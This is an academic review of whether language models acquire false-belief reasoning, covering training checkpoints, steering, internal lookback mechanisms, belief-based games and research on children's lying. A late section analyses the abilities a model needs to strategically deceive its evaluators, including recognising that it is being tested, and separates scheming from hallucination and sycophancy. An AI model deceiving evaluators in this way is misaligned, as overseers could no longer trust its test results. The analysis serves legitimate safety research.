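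The Pythia result agrees well with the timing in OLMo 2. Pythia's training ended at almost exactly the amount of text that Kouwenhoven and colleagues give as the minimum for stable above-chance performance. Its training may just have stopped too early, so the result doesn't show that something in Pythia's design prevents it from learning about beliefs. The two families were also trained on different text, so the amount of text may not be the only reason for the gap.

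Rivière and colleagues also tested whether the models could follow the facts of a story. They added four kinds of sentence for the models to complete, about where the object was at the start, where it was at the end, who put it in the first location and who moved it to the second. The two kinds about location are much like the control questions in the Sally–Anne task.

In the 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy on three of the four questions improved before accuracy on the belief passages and generally stayed above it. The model learned to report where the book was at the start and the end, and that Anna had moved it. This order fits nearly every account, because a reader can't work out that Sean is wrong about the book without knowing where it is. The late belief scores are also more credible than if they had appeared before the model could follow the story.

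But when asked who first put the book in the box, the model tended to answer Anna throughout pretraining, although the correct answer was Sean. The researchers suspected that their wording caused the error, since the question about Sean used "put" and the one about Anna used "moved". They reworded the questions to differ only in the place named, but the bias remained.

This is a strange mistake for a model that can often predict where Sean will look. Sean expects to find the book in the box *because* he put it there and did not see Anna move it. The model also made mistakes about Anna, who always knows where the book is because she moved it. When the sentence began "Anna thinks", the model tended to choose the box, and what Sean had seen affected its answers about her. The model's correct answers about Sean don't seem to come from a coherent record of who did what and who knows what.

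Post-training then improved the 13-billion-parameter model on its weakest kind of false-belief story, which ends with a character going to get the object. The model had presumably learned the relevant grammar trillions of tokens earlier, so a lack of grammar cannot explain the weakness. A supporter of the conversation account might point out that post-training teaches a model to respond to what another person wants. But it also teaches the model to answer questions, and that alone might bring out something it had already learned.

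We would expect these failures if text alone could not fully teach a learner about beliefs. But the models in both studies are small by current standards, so it would be rash to generalise from them. Hu and colleagues cite several studies in which GPT-4 matched or outperformed adults on theory-of-mind tasks, including false belief, and others in which it or similar models failed after minor changes to a story. Outside researchers cannot follow the best-performing models through training. GPT-4's developer has not published its training data or checkpoints, so they cannot find out when it began to succeed or how much post-training contributed.

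### How much language a child hears

Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, estimate that children are exposed to between 2 and 7 million words a year, including speech they overhear. A child who passes a false-belief test at four has heard roughly 8 to 28 million words. The 300 billion tokens that OLMo 2 needed are between ten thousand and forty thousand times as many. (A token is often only part of a word, so the true ratio is somewhat lower.)

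The slowness with which language models learn to pass false-belief tests doesn't show that children must learn about beliefs from something other than language, because models are also extremely slow to learn grammar. Even 25 billion tokens is about a thousand times what the most talked-to four-year-old has heard. The same reasoning would imply that children don't learn grammar from language either.

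The gap between the two skills is more informative, because it compares the model with itself. Children typically begin to pass false-belief tests within months of mastering complement clauses. With a gap like the model's, a child who mastered them at three and a half would need to have heard twelve times as much language in total before she could pass, which at a constant rate would take until she was 42. Either children learn much more about minds from each sentence than these models do, perhaps because they can see what the speaker is talking about, or they also learn about minds from other sources.

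Neither of the model's two thresholds is fixed. The BabyLM Challenge, which Warstadt and colleagues organised, invited researchers to train models on no more than 10 million or 100 million words, many of them from transcribed speech. On the challenge's tests of grammar and language understanding, the winning design outscored models trained on trillions of words. Better methods might also reduce the amount of text needed for false-belief success. A bigger network might learn more from the same text, too. Trott and colleagues note that the adult human cortex has perhaps 850 times as many synapses as GPT-3 has parameters, though they warn that the two are hard to compare.

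### Why the order leaves necessity open

In every model tested so far, grammar appeared before false-belief success. De Villiers would predict this order, but so would almost anyone else. It is also somewhat unfair to use these results to support her, because the test is in English. A model that has not learned English grammar can't follow the story about Sean's book, so it has little chance of passing. Children with little language can take low-verbal tasks, but no similar test exists for a model that has only processed text.

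BLiMP is also the wrong grammar test for this purpose. It covers far more than complement clauses, and an average above 80% could hide a weakness in any one construction. More importantly, it measures whether a model assigns higher probability to acceptable sentences than to unacceptable ones. On de Villiers's account, the crucial step is learning that "She thinks that it is a bird" can be true when there is no bird. A model could pass BLiMP's test on that sentence and still infer from it that there is a bird.

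The memory-for-complements test comes closer to measuring that step, and researchers could adapt it for checkpoints. The model would read the item about the bug and the leaf, then complete a sentence about what the woman said. Researchers would have to reword that sentence carefully, because a model can often get the right answer by finding a repeated phrase and copying the word that followed it the first time. Running the test on OLMo 2 would take little compute. If the model passed it only after passing the false-belief stories, that would be strong evidence against the necessity claim, at least for models.

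### Training a model without complement clauses

A stronger test would be to remove complement clauses from the training text and see whether the model still learns to pass false-belief tasks. Nobody appears to have published this experiment, but *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes a suitable method, called Filtered Corpus Training. Researchers train two otherwise identical models, one on a full corpus and one on a copy without a particular construction, and compare their performance. In one example, they remove every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, such as "a sketch of lights". They then test whether the model trained on the remaining text still favors "doesn't" over "don't" after "a sketch of lights". If it does, it has learned the rule from other kinds of sentence.

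For the false-belief experiment, the filter would remove sentences in which a verb like "say" or "think" has a tensed clause as its object. A third model should lose the same amount of text in relative clauses, to control for the general effect of having less complex grammar to learn from. All three would then take the versions of the test that end with Sean going to get the book, since these don't require the filtered model to complete a kind of sentence it has never seen. If only the model without complement clauses failed, that would be the best evidence yet that these clauses matter to a learner of this kind. If that model passed and really did lack the grammar, complement clauses would not be necessary for passing, at least for a model.

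Finding the sentences to remove is difficult. Researchers usually run a parser, a program that labels the grammatical relations in each sentence, and delete the sentences that match a pattern. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) did this on a corpus of 100 million words to study how models learn to form questions. Its filter removed 0.22% of the sentences, and a separate filter for reflexives like "herself" removed 0.067%. The researchers checked the filters by reading 1,000 possible cases of each construction. Results can still depend on details of the procedure. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) rebuilt twelve filters from an earlier study with a newer version of the parser. Most removed nearly the same share of the corpus as before, but the filter for passives removed 4.30% instead of 2.67%.

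Complement clauses would be harder to filter out. English speakers often omit "that", so a filter can't just search for the word. The clauses are also very common. *Under the Influence* (2026) targeted constructions chosen to be rare enough that removing them would leave the rest of the training data largely undisturbed. Most of the sentences its filters missed had missing spaces or were otherwise corrupted, so the parser didn't analyse them correctly. A few such sentences may not matter when the construction is rare and the corpus is small. But if a filter caught 99% of the complement clauses in a corpus of 5 trillion tokens, the remaining 1% would be as many as normally occur in 50 billion tokens, which is hundreds of times more language than a child hears by the age of thirteen.

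Removing these sentences also removes much of what the corpus says about people's thoughts. If the filtered model failed, it might be because it had read too little about people who are mistaken, which the conversation account would explain equally well. Another language model could instead rewrite the sentences while keeping their content. "Sally thinks that the marble is in the basket" could become "According to Sally, the marble is in the basket", which attributes the same false claim to her without making it the object of a verb. If a model trained on the rewritten text passed as easily as one trained on the original, the content of such sentences would seem to matter more than their syntax.

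The experimenters would also have to check that the filtered model had not learned to interpret complement clauses anyway, because then its success on false-belief tasks would not count against de Villiers. Models can sometimes infer a construction from related ones, and a corpus without "She thinks that it is a bird" would still contain "She wants it to be a bird" and "the idea that it is a bird".

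Cost may be the main reason nobody has run this experiment. A corpus of 10 million words would be the natural choice, since it corresponds to what a child hears in the first two to five years, and a university could afford to train on it. But the comparison is only informative if the model trained on the full corpus passes the test. Pythia models trained on 299 billion tokens did not pass, so two small models trained on 10 million words would most likely both fail, which would show nothing about complement clauses. With current methods, the experiment probably requires several models of at least 7 billion parameters, each trained on hundreds of billions of tokens or more.

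Rabkina, McFate and Forbus (2018), in *Bootstrapping from Language in the Analogical Theory of Mind Model*, ran a much smaller simulation of the same idea. They modelled Hale and Tager-Flusberg's training study with a program that reasons by analogy. The program was given eight stories in which a boy says he did one thing but really did another, such as saying he kissed Grover when he had kissed Big Bird. It stored the structure the stories shared, in which the clause after "said" contradicts what really happened, and matched it to the structure of the false-belief tests. It then answered every false-belief question correctly, but it answered none correctly when trained on eight stories with relative clauses instead.

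The children in the original study showed the same contrast less sharply, with about 4.5 correct answers out of 6 after complement training and about 1 after relative-clause training. The simulation shows one way hearing about false statements could help someone reason about false beliefs. However, it can't show that complement clauses are necessary, because the researchers built much of the result into the program's input. They coded the false-belief tests as a belief nested inside reality and gave the complement stories a matching nested structure, but coded the relative clauses without one. A model trained on raw text isn't given such structures and has to learn them.

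Researchers could also vary the corpus in broader ways. Trott and colleagues suggest training some models mainly on dialogue and others mainly on essays, to separate what a learner gets from each of conversation, mental verbs and syntax. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest leaving out stories in the standard false-belief format. They worry that OLMo 2 may have learned how such stories usually go and come to predict a mistake after the word "thinks".

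## Whether language models track beliefs or follow the wording

In 2026, Trott and colleagues tested 41 open language models on the 192 passages. Whether Sean had seen Anna move his book reliably affected the answers of only 14 models. The 41 models averaged 56.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and the best of them, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5%. People scored 82.7%. Seven larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, were all sensitive to what Sean had seen, but the best of those scored only 73.4%.

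Trott and colleagues also asked whether the statistics of text could explain people's answers. They used each model's probabilities to predict which place people would name, and found that adding what Sean had seen improved the prediction for every model. So none of the models had fully learned from text what people do when they read these passages.

These scores do not show how the better models reach their answers. Much depends on the last sentence of the passage.

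### "Sean thinks the book is in the"

The right answer is the same whether the passage ends in a complement clause about what Sean thinks or with Sean going to get the book. Kouwenhoven and colleagues give these accuracies for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining:

| | "Sean thinks the book is in the" | "Sean goes to get the book from the" |
|---|---|---|
| Sean did not see the move (false belief) | 94% | 54% |
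| Sean saw the move (true belief) | 19% | 90% |

The model scores almost perfectly on false-belief stories ending in "thinks", but it gets 81% of the "thinks" passages wrong when Sean has watched Anna move the book and so has no false belief. A researcher who used only the false-belief stories would have missed these errors.

After "thinks", the model names the book's original place 94% of the time if Sean missed the move and 81% of the time if he saw it. After "goes", the figures are 54% and 10%. What Sean saw should decide the answer, but changing it shifts the model's choice by about 28 percentage points on average, while changing the ending shifts it by about 55.

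Trott and colleagues found the same bias in people, who were also more likely to name the original place after "thinks". The effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the range for the models. A likely explanation is that a speaker who knew Sean was right would normally say "Sean knows", so "thinks" hints that he may be wrong. Linguists call this hint an anti-presupposition. A model could learn it from text, because writers often use "thinks" for doubtful or mistaken beliefs.

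Text therefore seems to be enough for a model to learn what "thinks" suggests. The 41 models were less good at working out who is in a position to know something, since what Sean had seen affected people's answers more than any model's.

Larger models are not free of the bias. Across the 17 models that Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested, accuracy on false-belief stories rose with size while accuracy on true-belief stories fell. Post-training had mixed effects. Models trained to follow instructions did somewhat better on the hard false-belief passages that end in an action, but models trained for reasoning did worse on them. (The test gave these models no chance to reason in writing first.)

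### Adding "thinks" from the inside

To test whether the model's internal response to "thinks" causes its answers, Kouwenhoven and colleagues used a method called steering. Each layer of a network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. The researchers recorded the activations of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, post-trained to follow instructions, at the end of passages that differed only in whether they ended in "thinks" or "goes". They subtracted the "goes" activations from the "thinks" activations to get what they call a "think vector". They could then add this vector while the model read a passage that ended in "goes", or subtract it while the model read one that ended in "thinks". For each story, they built the vector from the other 11, so that it could not carry information about the story itself.

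In the layers where steering worked best, adding the vector to "goes" passages made the model more accurate when Sean had a false belief and less accurate when he had a true one. Subtracting it from "thinks" passages had the opposite effects. However, adding the vector to false-belief passages that ended in "thinks" made the model less accurate, perhaps because its accuracy there was already close to perfect.

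This is good evidence that something in the model's response to the ending drives its choice of place. It is less clear that the word "thinks" is responsible, because the two endings also differ in grammar. One has a complement clause and the other describes an action. A vector made from "Sean thinks the book is in the" and "Sean knows the book is in the" would hold the grammar constant and isolate the verb. Kouwenhoven and colleagues recommend trying other verbs, such as "believe" and "assume".

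### A lesson about meaning or a shortcut

In the crucial step of de Villiers's account, a child learns that the clause after "say" or "think" can be false, whereas the OLMo 2 models seem to have learned that it probably is false. This is still a lesson about meaning, and if the anti-presupposition account is right, it concerns exactly the contrast between "think" and "know" that the complement-syntax hypothesis relies on. To that extent, the results fit the hypothesis fairly well.

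But de Villiers's account requires the learner to use the knowledge that a belief may be false. A reader who knows that Sean may be wrong should check what he saw and, if he saw the object being moved, conclude that he is right. The model often bases its answer on the verb without taking into account what Sean saw.

The clearest sign of this is the 13-billion-parameter model's mistakes about Anna, who moved the book herself. Rivière and colleagues estimate that the word "thinks" raised the odds that the model would wrongly name the original place by a factor of about nine, while what Sean had seen changed them by a factor of about two and a half. Of the other models they tested, only the smallest Pythia, with about a thousandth as many parameters, made this mistake about Anna.

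The timing of changes in accuracy during pretraining also suggests a shortcut. Late in the training of the 13-billion-parameter model, its accuracy suddenly rose on false-belief passages that end in an action and, at the same points, suddenly fell on true-belief passages that end in "thinks". Both changes would occur together if the model were simply becoming more likely to name the original place, so some of its apparent progress in understanding Sean may only reflect that tendency.

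The model's association with "thinks" can't explain all of its answers. The passages that end with Sean going to get the book contain no mental verb, yet the model still names the original place 44 points more often when he missed the move. This suggests that the model is somewhat sensitive to what a character saw, but also has a strong association with "thinks" that can help or hurt its answers depending on the story.

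If complement clauses taught models to reason about beliefs, extra practice with them might help, as it has helped some children. *The Alignment Formula* (Zgreabăn, 2024) tested this on small models that answer questions by picking out words from a text. After further training on questions containing complement clauses, the models got better at ordinary question answering but no better at false belief, where they got at most about half of the answers right, compared with about 70% for people. The experiment is little evidence against de Villiers, because such weak models might fail whatever they practised, and they practised on questions rather than on stories in which someone says or thinks something false.

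### The transparent bag

The argument over shortcuts began with more optimistic results. Michal Kosinski tested models on 40 new false-belief tasks, written by a research assistant who did not know his hypothesis, so that the models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as a six-year-old. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in language models as a by-product of learning language, or the tasks had never measured it in people. James Strachan and colleagues then found that GPT-4 did at least as well as people on indirect requests, false beliefs and misdirection.

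Tomer Ullman replied by making small changes to the stories. *Understanding Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, describes the best-known change. In the original story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that anyone could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often still answered that the character believed it was chocolate. Natalie Shapira and colleagues ran a wider set of such stress tests and attributed the models' successes to shallow heuristics.

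Ullman also co-wrote the review by Hu and colleagues, who think that much of the disagreement is explained by their distinction between matching people's behaviour and matching the computation behind it. Most of the favourable results concern the answers models give, while most of the unfavourable ones are meant to show that models reach those answers in the wrong way, so both can be correct.

Hu and colleagues also see problems with altered stories. An altered story may test general reasoning as well as theory of mind, since a reader has to notice the word "transparent" and work out what follows from it. And once a failure is public, a developer can train the next model on it, which may fix that example without changing how the model handles similar ones.

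*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) uses a newly written task for each of Ullman's principles instead of the published examples. Models trained to reason before answering, including GPT-5 and Claude, handled such changes more reliably than earlier models had. Ullman's examples are therefore a poor guide to what recent models can do.

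De Haan and colleagues do not think that these models have a new form of theory of mind. They cite research suggesting that reasoning training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions its base model could already reach. That may be so, but critics had used brittleness as their main evidence that models were computing the answers in the wrong way. Success on new tasks of the same kind has to count somewhat in favour of theory of mind if failure on the transparent-bag task counted against it.

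### How a model looks up what someone believes

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) takes a more direct approach, examining the computation inside three open models, the largest with 405 billion parameters. The results were more favourable to the models than those of Shapira's stress tests. In one of the paper's stories, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills one opaque container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. If Bob could not see what Carla was doing and the model is asked what he believes her container holds, the right answer is "unknown".

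The researchers concluded that the model gives each character, container and drink a label that marks it as the first or second of its kind in the story. At the word for each drink, the model also stores the labels of the character and container that go with it. When the question mentions Carla and her container, the model uses their labels to find the matching drink and retrieve that drink's label. It then uses the drink's label to retrieve the word "coffee". The researchers call each of these two steps a lookback.

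They tested this account by copying activations from one story into another. The original story mentioned beer first and coffee second, and the correct answer was coffee. In the other story, the correct answer was tea, which came first. They copied activations from the end of the tea prompt into the same point in the coffee prompt. Copying from the later layers made the model answer "tea", as if they had pasted in the word itself. Copying from layers 34 to 52 made it answer "beer", the first drink in the original story, though this was the right answer to neither prompt. The activations at those layers therefore encoded something like "the first drink", and the model had not yet retrieved which drink that was.

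When a story states that Bob can observe Carla's actions, a further lookback lets the model use information about Carla to answer a question about Bob. Prakash and colleagues are less certain what information this step retrieves.

These experiments show that the models use a general procedure rather than merely repeating an answer they have often seen after similar words. The researchers could predict how this procedure would go wrong, but they analysed only questions that the models had answered correctly, and they told the models outright who could see whom. Bob and Carla each fill their own container and nobody moves anything, so a character may not know something but never holds a false belief.

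The procedure also resembles what Apperly and Butterfill call registration, in which an infant links a person, an object and a place without representing a belief as such. A record linking Carla, a container and coffee would work equally well for a question about what Carla poured or owns. Such a record doesn't require a proposition of the kind a complement clause expresses.

There is some evidence that models have more general mechanisms for social reasoning. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) compared theory of mind with pragmatic reasoning, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Across 48 models, accuracy on the two correlated at 0.68, and theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatic scores better than scores on BLiMP and a test of simple inferences did. The researchers also examined the models' internals and found what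 they call suggestive evidence that the two abilities share mechanisms. Their caution is appropriate because their comparison of predictors accounted for model size only in three broad bands, and more capable models tend to do better on both kinds of test.

### Ask, tell or pass

In all of these tests, a model describes or predicts what a character believes. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) uses a game in which the model has to act on such beliefs. The model is player A, with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. It reads a description of people entering and leaving a room and moving objects between a bag, a box and a basket. Nobody outside the room knows what happens inside it. The model is then told which player will have to name the contents of a container. A correct answer earns that player's team a point.

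Before the answer, the model can ask another player what a container holds or tell them. It loses half a point for either action and nothing for passing. If B has to say what is in the bag but left the room before someone swapped the object, the model should tell B what the bag now holds. If B already has the right answer, the model should pass.

In two of the four tasks, the teammate has to answer, and the model must distinguish a teammate with a false belief from one who knows the answer, or from one who is out of the room but still has a true belief. The third task tests whether the model helps its teammate but not its opponents. In the fourth, the model has to answer and must recognise whether its own information might be out of date. A model that always chose the same one of the two plausible actions would score 50%.

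Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 on 26 kinds of scenario, with ten versions of each. Ackerman also recruited ten people to play through AI alignment discussion channels, and suspects that they were more attentive than average, so their good results show mainly that the game makes sense. A search of four large public text collections found few or no matches for the game's distinctive phrases, so the models are unlikely to have learned the right moves from a similar game.

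When models had to choose an action at once, without a reasoning trace, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. The most recent models did as well as people on the tasks about other players, but no model did notably better than chance on the task about its own knowledge. With a reasoning trace, the best models were close to perfect on all four tasks.

One scenario shows the gap between modelling others and modelling oneself. C puts an apple in the box, the model leaves the room while the other players stay, and the model is told it will have to say what is in the box. Without a reasoning trace, GPT-5 passes instead of asking its teammate, as if it were certain that the box still holds the apple. With a trace, it works out that someone could have moved the apple while it was away, and gives up half a point to ask. Ackerman notes that children also learn to recognise this kind of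 ignorance in themselves relatively late, after the age of five.

Ackerman ran two controls to find out why models failed without a reasoning trace. One replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. The table gives averages for the seven more capable models that were still available.

| Task (no reasoning trace) | With the story | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Teammate's knowledge or false belief | 89% | 98% |
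| Teammate's true or false belief | 64% | 97% |
| Teammate or opponent | 61% | 77% |
| The model's own knowledge | 53% | 92% |

The models could therefore apply the rules and choose sensible actions once they had the list. Their main difficulty was working out from the story what each player believed. The very large gain on the last task is less impressive than it looks, because the list also indicated that things can happen while the model is out of the room.

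In the other control, six models read the original stories and answered direct questions. They were right 95% of the time about whether B knew what was in the container, and 99.7% of the time about what B falsely believed it contained. They were right only 61.5% of the time about their own knowledge. So a model may say what B believes and still fail to act on it. However, the 99.7% comes only from stories in which B is mistaken, so a model that tends to treat any reported belief as false would also do well on that question.

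Ackerman also checked whether the models were just losing track of long stories. For models without a reasoning trace, adding irrelevant events made little consistent difference, but adding changes in what the players knew or believed made them less accurate. A model would be expected to show this pattern if it updated a record of each player's beliefs and could make only a limited number of updates at once.

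Without a reasoning trace, models mostly erred by telling the answering player what was in the container when that player already knew or was an opponent. Reasoning helped most by preventing this error. It also made models more likely to lie to opponents, and better at lying only when the opponent would otherwise have answered correctly. The latest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors.

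Two more studies tested models by their actions. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) examines whether models can plan actions that lead others to hold particular beliefs. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the false-belief tasks, people on about 55% and Claude Opus 4.1 on about 36%. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play a version of rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned to different depths about the player's next move. GPT-5 adjusted its own depth of reasoning to each opponent and did better than the human players. An upper limit on models' abilities based on the small open models would clearly be too low, although success against a program may also come from recognising patterns in its moves.

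### Reasoning traces as scaffolding

A reasoning trace is language that a model produces while working on a problem. If traces are what allow models to act on beliefs, models seem to fit the online version of the complement-syntax hypothesis, on which a thinker needs the grammar every time it reasons about beliefs. Men with severe aphasia passed false-belief tests after losing their grammar, so adults do not seem to need it, but models might.

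Ackerman's list gives this idea some support. It contains sentences with complement clauses, such as "B believes the bag contains an apple", and Ackerman observes that models typically restate what each player knows in much the same way in their traces before choosing an action. When given these sentences, capable models did well without writing a trace. Six of the seven weakest models showed no consistent improvement, so stating the beliefs is not enough for a model that can't work out how to act on them.

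But the list changes two things at once. It states B's belief in a complement clause, and it also spares the model from working out what B believes, which is the hard part. A bare table with the entries "B", "bag" and "apple" would give the same information without a complement clause. If models did as well with the table, the grammar would not be what helps them. Nobody seems to have tried this simple comparison.

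A trace also gives a model more computation. A model that must act immediately has to decide in one pass through its layers, and each token of a trace adds another pass. The wording of the trace may also matter for reasons unrelated to complement clauses. In Ackerman's task about the model's own knowledge, traces that called the player "I" succeeded more often than those that called it "you", but in traces with a great many uses of "I", the model tended to insist wrongly that it knew the answer.

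Another game studied by Sohail and colleagues gives reason not to take a trace's content at face value. An employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. Asking models to predict the employer's move before choosing their own raised the average payoff of all three models tested, from 18.5 to 27.8 for GPT-4.1, from 18.0 to 25.1 for DeepSeek and from 14.2 to 22.4 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's move better than chance, but DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did worse. DeepSeek and Gemini therefore cannot have gained by correctly working out what their opponent would do. They may have gained by varying their moves more, since the groups that switched more often also tended to earn more.

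More reasoning doesn't always help, either. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on three sets of theory-of-mind questions. Reasoning models did better on one set, worse on another and had mixed results on the third, HiToM, which has questions with up to four nested beliefs. On HiToM, OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% correct at its lowest reasoning setting to 69.3% at its highest. Some reasoning models improved when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options, which suggests they had been using their reasoning to compare the options with the story instead of working out the answer.

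The decline with longer reasoning may be partly an artefact of a limit on response length. Where they could, Gong and colleagues limited responses to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. The errors of one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, cluster at that length, so some of its wrong answers may be unfinished. Stopping a smaller model's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and making it answer raised its score from 48.1% to 70.6%, as one would expect if it had been running out of tokens. Short reasoning did help on the same questions. DeepSeek-V3, which does not normally reason before answering, improved from 66.5% to 72.3% when prompted to think step by step.

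Recent models depend less on a reasoning trace when answering questions about other people's beliefs. In Ackerman's comparison of true and false beliefs, GPT-5.2 chose correctly 98% of the time without a trace, compared with 63% for GPT-4o. But when the task depended on whether GPT-5.2 itself knew the answer, it still scored exactly 50% without a trace.

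## Modelling an evaluator's beliefs as a step towards strategic deception

Most of the tests described so far concern the beliefs of characters in a story or players in a game. When a developer tests a model, the beliefs that matter are the evaluator's beliefs about the model. A model that could represent those beliefs might be more helpful, for instance by noticing that the evaluator had misread an answer. It would also have part of what it needs for strategic deception, which means acting to give someone a false belief because that belief serves a goal.

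### A false answer about a supplement

A model needs four abilities to deceive an evaluator in this sense. It must be able to tell when it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It must represent the evaluator as someone with beliefs about it. It must represent that these beliefs may be false and that its own output affects them. And it must be able to choose its output to make those beliefs false.

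Suppose a model is asked a multiple-choice question about whether a food supplement treats anxiety, and it wrongly picks "Yes, the clinical evidence is strong". The lettered options alone may have led the model to classify the question as a test, since people who want advice seldom write that way. A spam filter classifies messages similarly, and nobody thinks it represents the sender's beliefs. So a model can classify a question as a test without representing anyone who will read the answer, let alone what that person might wrongly conclude from it.

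The answer could also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the test. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, use a claim like this one to distinguish three ways a model could come to make it. The model may lack accurate information and produce a plausible sentence. It may have evidence against the supplement but agree with what the user seems to think, because post-training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that is easier to achieve if the user believes in the supplement. Shi and colleagues call only the third case strategic, and they require evidence that the system pursues the objective, represents that misleading the person would advance it, and selects its output for that reason. A model that only lacks information can mislead people without any of the four abilities.

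Unlike an ordinary user, an evaluator presumably knows the right answer to her question, so the model's reply won't change her beliefs about the supplement, only her beliefs about the model. She might conclude that the model is bad at medicine, which is an ordinary belief about its abilities. But she might also conclude that the model believes the supplement works. That is a second-order belief, and reporting it takes one complement clause inside another: "The evaluator thinks that the model believes that the supplement works."

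### Children who lie but fail false-belief tests

*Understanding Large Language Models* adopts Wimmer and Perner's argument that deception indicates theory of mind, because nobody can try to give someone a false belief without understanding that people can have them. This is hard to dispute if the deception is intentional. *The Role of Cognition in Dishonest Behavior* makes a stronger claim, that theory of mind must develop before a person can behave dishonestly in any way. Evidence from children casts some doubt on that claim, because they start to lie at two or three, well before most of them pass a false-belief test.

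Children with a better theory of mind lie somewhat more. Lee and Imuta (2021), in *Lying and Theory of Mind*, combined 81 studies of 7,826 children aged two to fourteen and found a correlation of 0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation. A correlation this small doesn't refute the claim, because most older children in these studies would have passed a basic false-belief test long ago, and whether a child who can lie does so depends on many other things. The correlation was strongest for keeping up a lie and weakest for lying spontaneously. This makes sense because a single false statement may need little thought, but a child who has to answer further questions must keep track of what the listener now believes.

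A better test is to see whether any children lie but fail a false-belief task. In *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021) tested 97 Chinese children three times over about eight months. The children were just under four on average at the first test. Each child hid a sticker under one of two cups while the experimenter's eyes were closed. The experimenter then asked where it was and always chose the cup the child pointed to. The child kept the sticker only if the experimenter chose the empty cup.

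| | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of lies in 10 trials | 4.55 | 6.21 | 8.43 |
| Knew that people can want different things | 91% | 97% | 99% |
| Knew that someone may not know a fact | 33% | 60% | 89% |
| Passed the false-belief task | 10% | 30% | 51% |

At the first test, the children lied on an average of 4.55 of the ten trials, so at least 45% of them lied, even if every child who lied did so on all ten. Only 10% passed the false-belief task, so at least a third of the children lied and failed it. False-belief scores also did not predict which children would later lie more.

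Understanding that people can want different things predicted an increase in lying between the first two tests. But nearly all the children already understood this, so the result depends on the nine or so who didn't. Understanding that someone may not know a fact had a weaker association with later lying, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056).

A child could succeed in this game without understanding false beliefs, because a child can learn that pointing to the empty cup wins a sticker without considering what the experimenter thinks. Similarly, a model whose post-training rewarded agreement could learn to agree without considering what the evaluator believes. However, the false-belief score came from a single story, and a child who failed it may still have understood more than the answer showed. Some researchers have treated early deception as evidence of such understanding.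 *Small-scale deceit* (1989) used a hide-and-seek board game with 50 children between two and a half and five to challenge the view that children under four cannot understand false beliefs.

A child needs more than a rule about cups to adjust a lie to what the listener knows. In a dissertation on early lying, Klafka found that children do this at four, about when they begin to pass false-belief tests, and that false-belief understanding was related to spontaneous lying. *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports the same relationship in 109 children who had the chance to lie to win something for another person. Belief attribution therefore seems to matter for some kinds of lying, even though young children can mislead someone without it.

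### Teaching three-year-olds about minds

In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015), Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues tested whether learning about minds leads children to start lying. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, the procedure began with a version of the game with two cups. Children hid sweets and could keep a favourite sticker only if they won ten sweets. Ding and colleagues selected 42 children, aged about three, who told the truth on all ten trials and so lost every sweet.

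The researchers randomly assigned the children to one of two training groups for six sessions on alternate days. One group learned about mental states. For example, they guessed what was in a pencil box, found that it did not hold pencils, and then worked out what other people would think was inside. The control group did tasks about quantities and physical concepts.

The children who had learned about minds got better at theory-of-mind tasks and began to deceive the experimenter consistently, while the control group did not improve and lied significantly less. The difference lasted more than a month. Because the children were randomly assigned, this is much better evidence that understanding minds can lead a child to lie than a correlation would be. The training covered several mental-state concepts, though, so the lessons on false belief may not have been the cause. It also included questions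 with complement clauses, like "What would your friend think is in the box?", but the experiment did not test whether the grammar mattered.

The control group's behaviour is at least as relevant to whether deception requires belief attribution. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children’s prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, point out that Ding and colleagues repeated the game on six consecutive days after the training. Both groups lied more as the days went on, though the trained group always lied more than the control group. Children whose theory-of-mind scores had not improved also began to lie, perhaps because they were tired of losing. The training sped up a change that could happen without it, much as training in complement clauses may speed up false-belief reasoning without being necessary for it.

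Practising deception may also help develop theory of mind. Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that training children to deceive improves it. A child might begin with a trick that works and learn from using it that people can be fooled. If something similar holds for models, misleading behaviour that training happens to reward could come before any representation of beliefs and even help produce one, but there is no direct evidence of this.

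### Beliefs about beliefs

Older children face listeners who may suspect them. A girl who says she loves an ugly present might wonder whether her aunt thinks she is only being polite. Gao and colleagues studied such lies in Chinese nine- and ten-year-olds. Of the 115 children they recruited, 35 already lied politely about a disappointing gift and did not take part in the training. Others dropped out, leaving 66.

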